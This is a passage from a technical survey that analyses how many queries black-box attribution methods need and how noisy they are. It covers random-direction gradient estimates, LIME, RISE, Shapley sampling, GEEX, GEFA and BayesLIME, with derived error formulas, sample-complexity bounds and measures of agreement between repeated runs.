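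This extra term also explains a claim that seems to contradict the linear law. Cai and Wunder write that the variance of their gradient estimator is of order m² for a function made up of m terms. They cite *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, which makes the claim for the one-point estimate of a function that is a sum of D terms. The survey tests it on the function x₁ + x₂ + … + x_D, with noise centred on ½ for every input, and the variance does grow with the square of D. (The survey differentiates with respect to the width of the noise instead of its centre, but the cause is the same.) This function's value is about D/2, so f(x)² grows with D². Subtracting f(x) removes that term and leaves a variance of |a|² + aⱼ² = D + 1 for each input, which grows only linearly.

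The quadratic law therefore applies when f(x) is not subtracted and the function's value grows with the number of terms. There is no reason to expect a class score to grow with the number of pixels. Cai and Wunder also use mirrored pairs of perturbations, in which f(x) cancels. Once it has cancelled, splitting the inputs into groups that do not interact reduces the variance only linearly, not quadratically as they suggest.

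### How many directions guarantee a given accuracy

The relative error is an average over many runs, and a user may want a guarantee that holds for most single runs. Berahas and colleagues require the distance between the estimate and the true gradient to be at most θ times the gradient's length, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. In terms of relative error, the target is θ². For Gaussian directions, they prove that this many are enough:

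36d/(δθ²) + (3d + 24)/(16δ).

For directions from a sphere, the number is

[24d/θ² + 8d/(3θ) + 3d/8 + √d/3 + 13/6] × ln((d + 1)/δ).

For a 224×224 colour image, an allowed error of half the gradient's length (θ = 0.5) and a 10 per cent chance of failure (δ = 0.1), the Gaussian formula gives about 217 million directions and the sphere formula about 218 million. The two differ much more at lower failure probabilities. At 0.001, the Gaussian number rises to 22 billion, and the sphere number only to 288 million.

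These numbers are sufficient, but far fewer directions are enough. Setting the exact mean error (d + 1)/n equal to 0.25 gives n = 602,116, about 1/360 of the Gaussian bound. With this many inputs, the error in estimating a linear function's gradient hardly varies from run to run, so about 1 per cent more directions is enough for nine runs in ten to meet the target.

The bound is so much larger partly because it also covers curved functions and imprecise outputs, and partly because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality. That inequality holds for every distribution with a given variance, so it is very loose for an average of many small contributions. A tighter version in the same paper gives about 55 million.

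Berahas and colleagues also prove a bound in the other direction. Even for a linear function, a user needs more than

(1 − 2√δ)(d + 1)/θ²

The bound is about 221,000 Gaussian directions in this example. The researchers consider it weak and check it by simulation. With 32 inputs and 128 directions, only about half of their runs had an error below half the gradient's length. This roughly matches the exact formula, which gives (32 + 1)/128, or 0.26, just above the target of 0.25.

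The sufficient number, the necessary number and the exact mean all grow at least linearly with d. Forward differences take only 150,529 queries for the same image. For this reason, Berahas and colleagues see no advantage in randomising the directions for standard optimisation methods, except perhaps when the outputs have some kinds of noise.

*Zeroth-Order Hybrid Gradient Descent* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes the choice between coordinate differences and random directions as a trade-off. When n is smaller than d, a full set of coordinate differences takes on the order of d/n times as many queries as n random directions, and its error is smaller by the same factor. With exact outputs, the gap in error is even wider, because a smaller step does not bring the error from random directions below about (d + 1)/n.

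### A limit on every method

No method can do much better with few queries unless it knows something about the gradient in advance. This holds however the method chooses its directions or combines the results.

For a linear function with gradient a, comparing a query at x + v with f(x) again gives the number a·v. After n such queries, the user knows p, the part of a that lies in the space spanned by the n query directions. The rest of a, r = a − p, is perpendicular to every query direction, so the gradient p − r would have produced exactly the same outputs, and it has the same length as a.

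Any estimate e has cosine similarity (e·p + e·r)/(|e||a|) with the true gradient if that gradient is p + r, and (e·p − e·r)/(|e||a|) if it is p − r. The average of the two is e·p/(|e||a|), which is at most |p|/|a|. If both gradients are equally likely, no estimate has a higher average similarity than p.

The last step is to find the length of p. If the gradient's direction is unknown, so that all directions in the d-dimensional space are equally likely, then n of the d dimensions contain on average a fraction n/d of its squared length. The average cosine similarity is therefore at most √(n/d).

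Choosing each query in the light of earlier outputs doesn't help. After k queries, r is equally likely to point in any direction within the d − k dimensions that the user has not yet explored. Whichever new direction the user picks there, it captures on average a fraction 1/(d − k) of the squared length that is still missing. After n queries, the missing fraction is

(d − 1)/d × (d − 2)/(d − 1) × … × (d − n)/(d − n + 1) = (d − n)/d,

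the same as for directions fixed in advance. A method that works on every model has to work on linear ones, so the limit applies to it as well.

| Number of directions n | Cosine from averaging random directions | Best possible average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of d | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10% of d | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 50% of d | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Equal to d | 0.71 | 1 |

With few directions, plain averaging is close to the limit. For the 224×224 image and 5,000 directions, it gives 0.179, and the limit is 0.182. Scanning 5,000 randomly chosen values one at a time also gives about 0.18.

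When the number of directions is close to d, averaging wastes much of the information. Each query gives one linear equation in the d unknown derivatives, and d independent equations determine them exactly. Berahas and colleagues compare solving these equations with averaging, using the same d queries. For a linear function, solving the equations gives the exact gradient. Averaging gives the gradient multiplied by a random matrix that equals the identity matrix only on average, and the resulting error does not shrink with the step size. To reach a cosine of 0.9 on the 224×224 image, averaging needs about 642,000 queries, while the limit allows as few as 122,000, which is still 81 per cent of d.

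The proof assumes that the user knows nothing about the gradient's direction. A user who knows, for example, that only a few pixels matter can estimate it more accurately. Hübotter and colleagues use such knowledge in training neural networks, where the unknown gradient is with respect to the weights. Because the gradient for a layer's weights is built from the layer's inputs, they perturb the weights mainly in directions in which those inputs are strong. This brings the estimate closer to the gradient from backpropagation, but it requires reading the network's internal activations, which a user with black-box access cannot do.

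### Why zeroth-order training works with billions of parameters

Researchers who minimise functions without gradients have long known about the dependence on d. In *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) prove that methods using Gaussian directions usually need at most d times as many steps as ordinary gradient methods. (A convex function is bowl-shaped.) In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) study functions observed only through random samples. With two evaluations per sample, the error after k steps is proportional to √(d/k) instead of 1/√k, so reaching the same accuracy also takes d times as many steps. They also prove that no procedure using such evaluations can do better in the worst case, apart from constant and sometimes logarithmic factors.

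*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) showed that a large language model can be trained this way, although these results suggest that it should be hopeless, since the model can have thousands of times more parameters than a megapixel image has values. The paper's method, MeZO, fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further on a particular task. Gradients were available, but MeZO avoids computing them to save memory, because backpropagation took up to 12 times as much memory as running the model. Each MeZO step uses the mirrored estimate from a single Gaussian direction, so it takes two queries.

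For OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, one such estimate typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.000009 to the true gradient. MeZO still raised the model's accuracy on a sentiment task from 58.8 to 91.4 per cent in 20,000 steps, while backpropagation reached 92.0 per cent in 625. On 7 of 11 tasks, MeZO or one of its variants came within one percentage point of backpropagation or did better.

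Part of the explanation is that the errors of successive steps partly cancel, as in SPSA, but this alone would still leave training slower by a factor of d. Malladi and colleagues explain the rest through the curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

Suppose that an optimiser moves the parameters by −η times the estimated gradient, where η is the learning rate. Let a be the true gradient of the loss and H its matrix of second derivatives. For a Gaussian direction, a second-order Taylor expansion gives an average change in the loss of

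−η|a|² + (η²/2)(|a|²·tr(H) + 2aᵀHa).

The first term is the improvement, which is the same as with the exact gradient. The second is the damage from curvature, where tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures along d perpendicular directions. With the exact gradient, the damage would be only (η²/2)aᵀHa. The noise therefore adds to this damage only in directions where the loss curves.

Malladi and colleagues define the effective rank r as tr(H) divided by the largest curvature. If the loss curves equally in all directions, r equals d. If it curves equally in 100 directions and is flat in the rest, r is 100, regardless of the number of parameters. They prove that when r is small throughout the region around the current parameters, the slowdown is proportional to r/n instead of d/n.

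The MeZO paper did not measure r for its models because that would have taken too much computation. It relied instead on earlier findings that trained networks have few strongly curved directions. Two of its observations fit the explanation. Tuning all the parameters took about as many steps as tuning a small added set, and MeZO worked only when the input included a prompt that made the task resemble the model's original training, so that the model started close to a good solution.

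Later work has extended the method but has not removed its dependence on dimension. *Enhancing Zeroth-order Fine-tuning for Language Models with Low-rank Structures* (2024) outperforms MeZO on most of its datasets and tests models of up to 66 billion parameters. *AdaMeZO* (2026) adapts the step for each parameter and tests models of up to 30 billion. It also reports that with only 16 training examples per class, plain MeZO averages 64.8 per cent across the tasks on RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 350 million parameters, while training with gradients averages 73.0.

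In *ZIP*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found a direct effect of dimension. They tuned the prompt of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using 1, 8 or 64 adjustable prompt tokens. With exact gradients, more tokens could improve the results, especially a moderate number such as 8. But with estimated gradients, training became slower and less accurate as the number of tokens rose. They therefore reduced the number of adjustable parameters to 417. The slowdown need not contradict the results for MeZO, because additional parameters slow training only if the loss curves along them.

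Malladi and colleagues would like to apply MeZO to saliency and interpretability, among other areas, but their explanation of its success does not extend to attribution maps. An optimiser only has to lower the loss, so it can tolerate large errors in flat directions. Those errors stay in the trained parameters but hardly affect the model's behaviour. In an attribution map, an error in any pixel is visible, whether or not the classifier's score depends on that pixel. The relative error weights all directions equally, like a loss with the same curvature in every direction, and for such a loss the effective rank is d.

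## How LIME, RISE, Shapley sampling and estimated gradients inherit the problem

LIME, RISE and Shapley sampling hide parts of an image instead of adding a little noise to every value, but each altered image still differs from the original in many places. The other parts therefore add noise to the score for any one part, as the other d − 1 derivatives do in an estimated gradient. Here m, the number of regions that the method can hide separately, takes the place of d. A region can be a single pixel or a patch of thousands of pixels.

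### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on partly hidden copies of the image. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe its default procedure:

1. An algorithm called quickshift divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. Their photographs had about 60 each on average.
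2. LIME draws 1,000 masks. In each one, a coin toss for every superpixel decides whether it stays visible (zᵢ = 1) or LIME fills it with its own mean colour (zᵢ = 0).
3. LIME queries the classifier on each of the 1,000 copies.
4. It fits the formula β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + βₘzₘ to the outputs by least squares, with a small penalty on large coefficients. Copies that hide less of the image get more weight.
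5. It highlights the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

LIME gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original image, which is meant to keep the explanation local. A copy with a tenth of its superpixels hidden has a weight of 0.98, and a copy with half of them hidden has a weight of 0.50. But LIME hides each superpixel on a coin toss, so it almost never produces a copy with only a few hidden. With 60 superpixels, the chance of hiding ten or fewer is below one in ten million. LIME therefore explains the classifier mainly from images that are about half hidden.

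As the number of masks grows, the coefficients approach fixed values. If all copies have equal weight, the limit for region i is

βᵢ = (mean output when region i is visible) − (mean output when region i is hidden),

where coin tosses decide what happens to all the other regions. Garreau and Mardaoui also prove a bound on how many masks bring the coefficients close to their limit. For the default weights it grows as m⁷ × e⁶⁴, and e⁶⁴ alone is about 6 × 10²⁷, so the bound is no guide to practice. They say themselves that it gives poor control when m is large.

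On a linear classifier, the limit of a superpixel's LIME coefficient is the sum, over its pixels, of the classifier's weight times the difference between the pixel and its fill. Integrated gradients gives the superpixel the same total when the baseline is the fully filled image. Garreau and Mardaoui tested how closely the two methods agree on real networks by comparing their top five superpixels, dividing the number on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on 32×32 images, and 0.35 for Inception v3 on photographs, where a random choice would give about 0.05. LIME used 1,000 queries for each explanation, and integrated gradients used 20 gradients.

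### RISE

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, does without both the superpixels and the regression. As Cai and Wunder describe it, RISE draws a small random grid for each mask and enlarges it to the size of the image by interpolation. The masks therefore have soft edges that need not follow the edges in the photograph. RISE multiplies the image by each mask, queries the classifier, and scores pixel i by

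Rᵢ = (1/np) × the sum of (output for mask j) × (value of mask j at pixel i), for j = 1 to n,

where p is the average value of a mask. A pixel scores high if the classifier's output tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

If the masks contain only zeros and ones, RISE's score Rᵢ converges to the mean output when pixel i is visible. If a fair coin toss decides independently whether each region is visible, this limit equals the overall mean output plus half the coefficient that LIME converges to with equally weighted samples and the same regions and fill. Given enough queries, the two methods would then rank the regions identically.

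With fewer queries, RISE has the same weakness as the one-point gradient estimate, because it does not subtract a constant from the outputs. Suppose the outputs average 0.4 over coin-toss masks, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise variance in the map is then proportional to 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.17. Subtracting the average output first would reduce this to 0.1² = 0.01, so without the subtraction RISE needs 17 times as many masks to reach the same noise level.

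### Scores as covariances between masks and outputs

With coin-toss masks and equally weighted samples, LIME's coefficient for input i converges to the covariance between the output and zᵢ, divided by the variance of zᵢ. RISE's score converges to the same covariance divided by p, plus a constant. A gradient estimate from Gaussian noise converges to the covariance between the output and the noise added to input i, divided by σ². All three methods therefore estimate how the output varies with one random number while many others also change the output.

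An additive classifier shows how much noise this creates. Let the output be b + a₁z₁ + … + aₘzₘ, so that region i always contributes aᵢ when it is visible. Subtract the mean output, multiply by 4(zᵢ − ½), and average over n masks. Since 2zᵢ − 1 is +1 or −1 with equal probability, this is exactly the random-sign gradient estimate with m inputs instead of d. Its relative error is

(m − 1)/n.

With 60 superpixels and 1,000 masks, the relative error is 0.06. If each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224×224 image is its own region, the relative error is 50.

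LIME's regression avoids this noise because it estimates the effects of all the regions together. On an additive classifier, m + 1 suitable masks determine every coefficient exactly, apart from the effect of the penalty. On a real classifier, the estimates still contain noise from interactions, where the effect of one region depends on whether another is visible.

Let R² be the share of the variance in the outputs that the best additive formula explains. When n is much larger than m and all copies have equal weight, the relative errors are approximately

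averaging: m/(R²n)
regression: m(1 − R²)/(R²n).

With 60 regions, 1,000 masks and an R² of 0.5, the error is 0.12 for averaging and 0.06 for regression. If R² is 0.9, regression's error is a tenth of averaging's. But for any fixed R² below 1, both errors grow in proportion to m, the number of regions.

Regression also becomes impractical when each region is a single pixel. Without a penalty or other prior assumption, it needs more masks than regions. It uses an m × m table, which has 2.5 billion entries for 50,176 pixels.

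### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. For an image, the players are the regions. All regions start hidden and appear one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of region i is the increase in the output when region i appears, averaged over all possible orders. The values add up to the output for the full image minus the output for the fully hidden one.

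An exact calculation needs the output for every possible set of visible regions, and m regions have 2ᵐ such sets. For 60 regions, at a hundred queries a second, that would take about 365 million years.

Permutation sampling reveals an image's m regions one at a time, in a limited number of random orders, and records how much each region increases the classifier's output. Once the outputs for the full and fully hidden images are known, each order takes m − 1 new queries, so a thousand queries cover about 17 orders of 60 regions. If the classifier is additive, one order gives exact values because a region always adds the same amount. Otherwise, the variance of a region's estimate is the variance of its increase divided by the number of orders. For a fixed number of queries, the number of orders falls in proportion to 1/m. If each pixel of a 224×224 image is a region, a single order takes about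 50,000 queries.

KernelSHAP, the best-known estimator, obtains Shapley values from a regression much like LIME's, but it weights the masks differently and requires the fitted formula to match the outputs for the full and fully hidden images exactly. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) gives its sampling rule, under which the probability that s regions are visible is proportional to 1/[s(m − s)]. This favours masks that hide almost everything or almost nothing. With 60 regions, 22 per cent of KernelSHAP's masks show only one region or hide only one. LIME's coin tosses would almost never produce such masks. With KernelSHAP's weights, a regression on all possible masks gives the exact Shapley values.

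KernelSHAP approximates Shapley values by regression on a sample of masks. *Shapley Values* (2025) notes that its convergence to the right answer is an asymptotic result, which doesn't establish whether its estimates are unbiased for a finite number of masks. The paper gives the covariance matrix of the errors for large samples, which determines the constants in the rate of convergence.

A variant called unbiased KernelSHAP removes the question. It replaces the table of mask statistics that the regression computes from the sample with the table's exact expected value. The regression then turns into an average. Let v(S) be the output when the s regions in S are visible, and let D be the difference between the outputs for the full and fully hidden images. If one draws s uniformly from 1 to m − 1 and then picks s regions at random, the estimate is

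φᵢ = D/m + the average of [v(S) − Ds/m] × cᵢ(S),

where cᵢ(S) is (m − 1)/s if region i is visible and −(m − 1)/(m − s) if it is hidden. *Adalina* (2026) writes the estimator in essentially this form. It is again an average of outputs times centred mask entries. The price of being unbiased is that the additive effects of the other regions no longer cancel exactly within the sample, as they do in a regression.

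### How many queries guarantee accurate Shapley values

KernelSHAP was widely used before anyone had proven a bound on its error for a finite number of queries. In *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) proved what they believe to be the first such bounds. Their theorems cover KernelSHAP and related estimators, whether masks are sampled with or without replacement. They checked the estimates against exact Shapley values for decision-tree models with small and medium numbers of features. They also tested their implementation on small images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32×32 photographs), where it consistently did better than the standard KernelSHAP software.

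*Adalina* gives explicit numbers for unbiased KernelSHAP. If no output exceeds C in magnitude, then

(8C²m log m/ε²) × log(2/δ)

queries are enough to keep the distance between the estimated and true Shapley values below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Musco and Witter (2025), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, prove a guarantee of the same order, m log m, for a version of KernelSHAP that chooses its masks differently.

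The number of queries grows as m log m, which is only slightly faster than linear, but the constants are large. For 60 regions, outputs between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.1 and a 10 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives about 590,000 queries. For 50,176 single pixels, it gives 1.3 billion.

A fixed ε also allows a larger relative error as m grows. If the regions share a total of 1 equally, each has a Shapley value of 1/m, and the whole vector has length 1/√m. For 60 regions this length is 0.13, so an error of 0.1 is most of it. For 50,176 pixels it is 0.0045, so even an estimate of all zeros would be well within 0.1 of the truth. To keep the error below a fixed fraction of the vector's length, ε must shrink as 1/√m, and the bound then grows as m² log m. The bound gives a sufficient number of queries, and an easy classifier may need far fewer.

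### Where the analogy with gradients ends

A gradient describes the effect of small changes to the image, but hiding a region is a large change. The difference shows in a simple detector that outputs 1 when it finds a certain bright shape and 0 otherwise. Garreau and Mardaoui show that if the shape covers parts of p regions, and hiding any one of them breaks the shape, LIME's coefficient for each of these regions is about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹ when the weights are nearly equal. The limits for the other methods follow from the methods' definitions.

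| Method | Score of each region of the shape, p = 3 | p = 10 | Score of the other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the original image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hiding one region at a time | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| LIME with equal weights | 1/4 | 1/512 | 0 |
| RISE with coin-toss masks | 1/4 | 1/512 | Half as much |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/10 | 0 |

The gradient is zero because a slight change in brightness does not break the shape. The other methods all detect the shape but disagree about how much each region matters, because they hide different amounts of the rest of the image. None of their scores approximates a derivative, and more queries would not make them agree.

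The detector also shows that the number of queries a method needs depends on more than m. With ten regions in the shape, a coin-toss mask shows the whole shape once in 1,024 draws on average. A LIME run with 1,000 masks has a 38 per cent chance of never showing it, in which case every output is 0 and therefore every coefficient is too. Permutation sampling cannot miss the shape, since every order ends with the full image. But each order gives all the credit to whichever of the ten regions appears last, so after 17 orders one or two of the ten will typically still have a score of zero.

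A smaller step size reduces the noise from curvature in a gradient estimate, but masks have no step size to reduce because each region is either visible or hidden. Making more queries does not remove the interactions between regions.

The scores also depend on what replaces a hidden region. *GLIME* (2023) lists black, a blurred version of the region and its average colour as common choices. By default, LIME fills a hidden superpixel with its average colour, which changes little because quickshift picks superpixels for their uniform colour. An evenly blue patch of sky looks the same hidden or visible, so its coefficient is zero even if the classifier relies on the blue.

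For Shapley values, Sarpong and Commey distinguish replacing hidden features with reference content from averaging over content that is plausible given what is still visible. The two methods agree only if the features are independent, and the regions of a photograph are not. Averaging also requires a model of what photographs look like.

### A version of LIME that agrees with SmoothGrad

LIME can also use small perturbations. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) studies C-LIME, a variant for continuous inputs. C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to every input value, queries the model on each noisy copy, and fits a linear regression with equal weights and no penalty, whose coefficients are the explanation.

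They prove that C-LIME and SmoothGrad converge to the same vector when both use the same noise. For independent noise with variance σ², its i-th entry is

cov(f(a), aᵢ)/σ²,

where a is the noisy input. For C-LIME, this is the usual formula for a regression slope when the inputs vary independently. For SmoothGrad it follows from Stein's lemma, which for Gaussian noise is the same result as the likelihood-ratio identity. Either way the limit is the gradient of the smoothed model.

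The two methods differ in how many samples they need to get there. Agarwal and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad comes within ε of the limit, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if the number of samples is at least a constant times

(G/ε)² ln(d/δ),

where G is the largest length that the gradient can have. For C-LIME on a model with outputs between −1 and 1, the corresponding number is a constant times

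d ln(d/δ)/q²,

where q is the smallest of εσ², εσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖ and 1/σ². The factor of d appears only for C-LIME, whose samples are single outputs and not whole gradients. On a linear function, SmoothGrad is exact after one gradient, and C-LIME needs d + 1 queries.

C-LIME's bound also grows rapidly as σ shrinks, but in the paper's experiments, smaller σ gave faster convergence. The paper suggests that the growth may come from its worst-case style of proof. This is plausible, because the regression fits an intercept that absorbs f(x), and a smooth model is nearly linear over small perturbations. A model that jumps between two outputs would be harder to fit.

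In the same experiments, the two explanations nearly matched after only about 100 perturbations, far fewer than the theory requires. But the models had 2, 11 and 15 inputs, so there were several times as many perturbations as unknown slopes. On a photograph, 100 perturbations leave nearly all the slopes undetermined.

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that two inputs a distance r apart have explanations that differ by at most rG/2σ, whatever the input dimension. This bound applies to explanations in the limit of infinitely many queries. With few queries, two runs of C-LIME can differ by much more, even on the same image.

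### GEEX

Cai and Wunder propose GEEX (gradient-estimation-based explanation), a method for producing maps like those of integrated gradients from queries alone. The obvious way to do this is to replace each exact gradient with an estimate from a batch of noisy queries. The user would then have to divide the queries between more points on the line from the baseline x′ to the image x and more directions at each point.

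GEEX avoids the choice by drawing a new position for every perturbation:

1. Draw a position α uniformly between 0 and 1, and Gaussian noise e with standard deviation σ for every input.
2. Query the classifier at x′ + α(x − x′) + e.
3. Multiply the output by e/σ², the factor from the likelihood-ratio identity.
4. Average these products over all the queries, and multiply the average for input i by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

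Cai and Wunder draw the noise in mirrored pairs. The noise does not depend on the image, so it can be generated once and reused for every explanation.

Using only one direction at each position loses almost no precision. Cai and Wunder prove that on a stretch of the line where the classifier is linear, k estimates from different positions are together as precise as k estimates from one position. Where the gradient changes along the line, the variation adds a variance of about the gradient's squared length to each sample, but the random directions already contribute about d times as much.

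The joint sampling removes the error from using only a few points on the line, but not the dependence on d. For Inception v3, Cai and Wunder use 5,000 queries, or 2,500 mirrored pairs, on images with 268,203 values. With independent noise and a linear classifier, the estimated gradient would have a relative error of 107 and a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with the true gradient. To counter this, Cai and Wunder blur the noise so that neighbouring pixels change together.

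Cai and Wunder prove that their method shares several properties with integrated gradients. Some hold for any number of queries. An input that equals its baseline value always scores exactly zero, because the last step multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With the same noise throughout, the explanation for the sum of two models is the sum of their explanations.

Other properties hold only in the limit, as Cai and Wunder state:

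- Completeness requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′). For a linear classifier whose gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with x − x′, the total from 2,500 pairs is typically off by 20 per cent.
- Sensitivity requires a non-zero score for an input that alone differs from the baseline and alone changes the output. With few queries the score is almost certainly not zero, but it can have the wrong size or even the wrong sign.
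- Insensitivity requires a score of zero for an input that the model ignores. With finite samples such an input gets noise instead, about as much as any other input that differs equally from its baseline.

Even with unlimited queries, GEEX's scores add up to the change in the smoothed model's output, F(x) − F(x′). For f = x³ with a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and σ = 0.3, GEEX converges to 1.27, although f rises by only 1. In their proof, Cai and Wunder treat the terms beyond first order as averaging to zero, which is correct for a quadratic function but not for x³.

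### GEFA

*GEFA* (Cai, Ardoin and Wunder, 2025) moves the estimation from pixel values to a proxy space that describes which features are present, so it can explain models with any type of input. It still integrates estimated gradients along a path, but the results are unbiased estimates of Shapley values.

The link between gradients and Shapley values comes from older mathematics. Let each region i be visible with probability qᵢ, independently of the others, and let V(q₁, …, qₘ) be the mean output. V changes smoothly with these probabilities even when the classifier's output jumps. Its partial derivative with respect to qᵢ is the mean output with region i visible minus the mean output with it hidden. When every probability is ½, this derivative equals LIME's equal-weight limit.

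To obtain Shapley values, give every region a random arrival time, uniform between 0 and 1. The regions then appear in a random order. When region i arrives at time t, each other region is already visible with probability t, so the expected increase in the output is the partial derivative of V at qⱼ = t for all j. Averaging over t gives

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂V/∂qᵢ(t, …, t) dt.

The Shapley value is therefore an integrated gradient of V along the line from "everything hidden" to "everything visible". For the shape detector with p regions, V equals tᵖ along this line, and its partial derivative with respect to each region is tᵖ⁻¹. This derivative equals LIME's value of 1/2ᵖ⁻¹ at t = ½, and its integral from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value, 1/p.

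The likelihood-ratio identity also applies to these random masks. A mask drawn with visibility t contributes its output times (zᵢ − t)/[t(1 − t)] to the estimate for region i. Each output therefore updates the estimates for all m regions, whereas permutation sampling uses each output in the differences for at most two regions. Cai and colleagues argue that computing these differences can waste information, and in their tests GEFA produced better explanations than traditional Shapley samplers. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) also avoids these differences. For each set size, it separately estimates the average output of sets with and without region i, and it proves that the result is unbiased.

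When two images differ only in region i, subtracting their outputs cancels the additive effects of all the other regions, so permutation sampling is exact for an additive classifier after one order. Multiplying whole outputs by mask entries uses every output for every region but loses this cancellation, so it is not always better. Even if one subtracts the mean output at each t, the other regions add a variance of (a₁² + … + aₘ² − aᵢ²)/n to the score for region i. LIME-style coin-toss masks with simple averaging give the same variance, and its sum over all regions again grows in proportion to m.

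## How unstable the maps are in practice

Explaining the same image twice with the same model produces two different maps, because each run draws new random perturbations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, call this inconsistency, and use "instability" for a separate problem, in which a negligible change to the input leads to a very different explanation. Exact gradients are also unstable in this sense. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, note that imperceptible changes to an image can drastically alter a map from integrated gradients while the prediction stays the same. More queries reduce the disagreement between runs on the same image, but they don't remove this sensitivity to small input changes.

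### How well two runs should agree

Let a be the true gradient of a linear function, and write the estimates from two independent runs as a + e and a + e′. The errors e and e′ average zero and are unrelated to each other, so the dot product of the two estimates averages |a|². The squared length of each estimate averages |a|² × (n + d + 1)/n, as before. Dividing gives

cosine similarity of two runs ≈ n/(n + d + 1).

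With n random directions and d inputs, the expected cosine similarity between two independent runs is about n/(n + d + 1). This is the square of each run's expected similarity to the true gradient, √(n/(n + d + 1)). A user can therefore estimate a map's accuracy without knowing the true gradient, by running the method twice and taking the square root of the cosine similarity between the two maps. For a 224×224 colour image and 5,000 directions, two runs should have a cosine similarity of about 0.032, which implies a similarity of about 0.18 to the true gradient. With so many inputs, the cosine similarity varies by only about 0.0025 from one pair of runs to the next, so a single pair is enough.

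The argument needs only independent errors that average zero, so it also works for LIME or Shapley sampling, where a is the map that the method would converge to. It can also predict how much more computation a user needs. If two runs have a cosine of c, the average of k runs has a cosine of about

√(kc/(1 + (k − 1)c))

with the limit. Psychologists use the same relation, the Spearman–Brown formula, to predict how much more reliable a longer test would be. With c = 0.032, reaching 0.9 takes about 128 runs of 5,000 directions, or 642,000 directions in all.

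Several mistakes can make two runs look more similar than they are. Many heatmaps show absolute values, and the absolute values of two independent vectors of Gaussian noise have a cosine of 2/π, or about 0.64. Comparing the signed scores avoids this. RISE adds nearly the same constant to every pixel's score, so two RISE maps can have a cosine close to 1 even if the differences between pixels are all noise. Subtracting each map's mean first removes this effect. The runs also need different random numbers, because two GEEX runs with the same stored noise give identical maps, however inaccurate they are.

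For methods that score a few dozen regions, researchers usually compare rankings instead. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two runs put the regions in the same order, 0 on average if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed. Kendall's W measures agreement across any number of runs on a scale from 0 to 1. For k runs, the average Spearman correlation over all pairs is (kW − 1)/(k − 1), so unrelated rankings give a W of about 1/k.

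A handful of runs is often enough to measure an explainer's stability. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) computes a stability measure from repeated runs of LIME, SHAP and DiCE (which explains a decision by finding inputs that would change it). The measure depended little on the number of runs, although five runs slightly distorted it on one dataset.

Repeated runs also provide a baseline for judging other changes in the scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines whether sorting numerical inputs into bins changes a model's explanations. LIME's scores changed in all six conditions, but only two of these changes were larger than those between repeated LIME runs on unchanged data.

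### Errors that repeated runs share

Agreement between runs measures variance but not bias. A program that always highlighted the centre of the image would produce identical maps on every run. Two runs of a gradient estimator converge to the gradient of the same smoothed model, and two runs of LIME fill hidden regions with the same colours, so their agreement doesn't show whether the smoothing or the fill was a good choice.

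Reducing the variance can even increase the bias. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2026) found that repeated SHAP runs can give substantially different explanations even when the model, input and prediction are fixed. SHAP replaces hidden features with values from a set of background examples. Summarising these examples by a few cluster centres made the runs agree better, but could move the explanations away from those based on the full set. A user who looked only at the agreement would prefer the summary. The paper recommends treating the output of a single run as one draw from a distribution.

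### Confidence intervals and stopping rules

A single run is enough to estimate the noise in a gradient estimate, which avoids doubling the number of queries by running the method twice. The gradient estimate is an average of n single-direction estimates. For each input, the standard error of this average is the standard deviation of the n values divided by √n.

In BayesLIME, Slack and colleagues model each output as the value of LIME's linear formula plus a random error, which has a larger variance for masks with less weight. Bayesian inference then gives a probability distribution for each coefficient instead of a single number. The distribution is centred on the usual LIME coefficient, and the range that contains 95 per cent of the probability is called a 95 per cent credible interval. BayesSHAP does the same for KernelSHAP.

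In one example, on data about criminal defendants, LIME's explanation with 100 perturbations contradicted its explanation with 2,000. BayesLIME's intervals overlapped at 100 perturbations, which indicated that the most important feature was still unclear, but had separated by 2,000.

The intervals were tested on photographs, each divided into 20 superpixels, using 100 masks. The coefficients from 10,000 masks served as the true values. Depending on the class of the image, BayesLIME's 95 per cent intervals contained these values 91 to 95 per cent of the time, and BayesSHAP's 89 to 95 per cent. The intervals are therefore about as wide as they should be, at least with five masks per region. But the 10,000-mask coefficients come from the same linear fit and the same method of hiding regions, so the test doesn't measure the bias of either.

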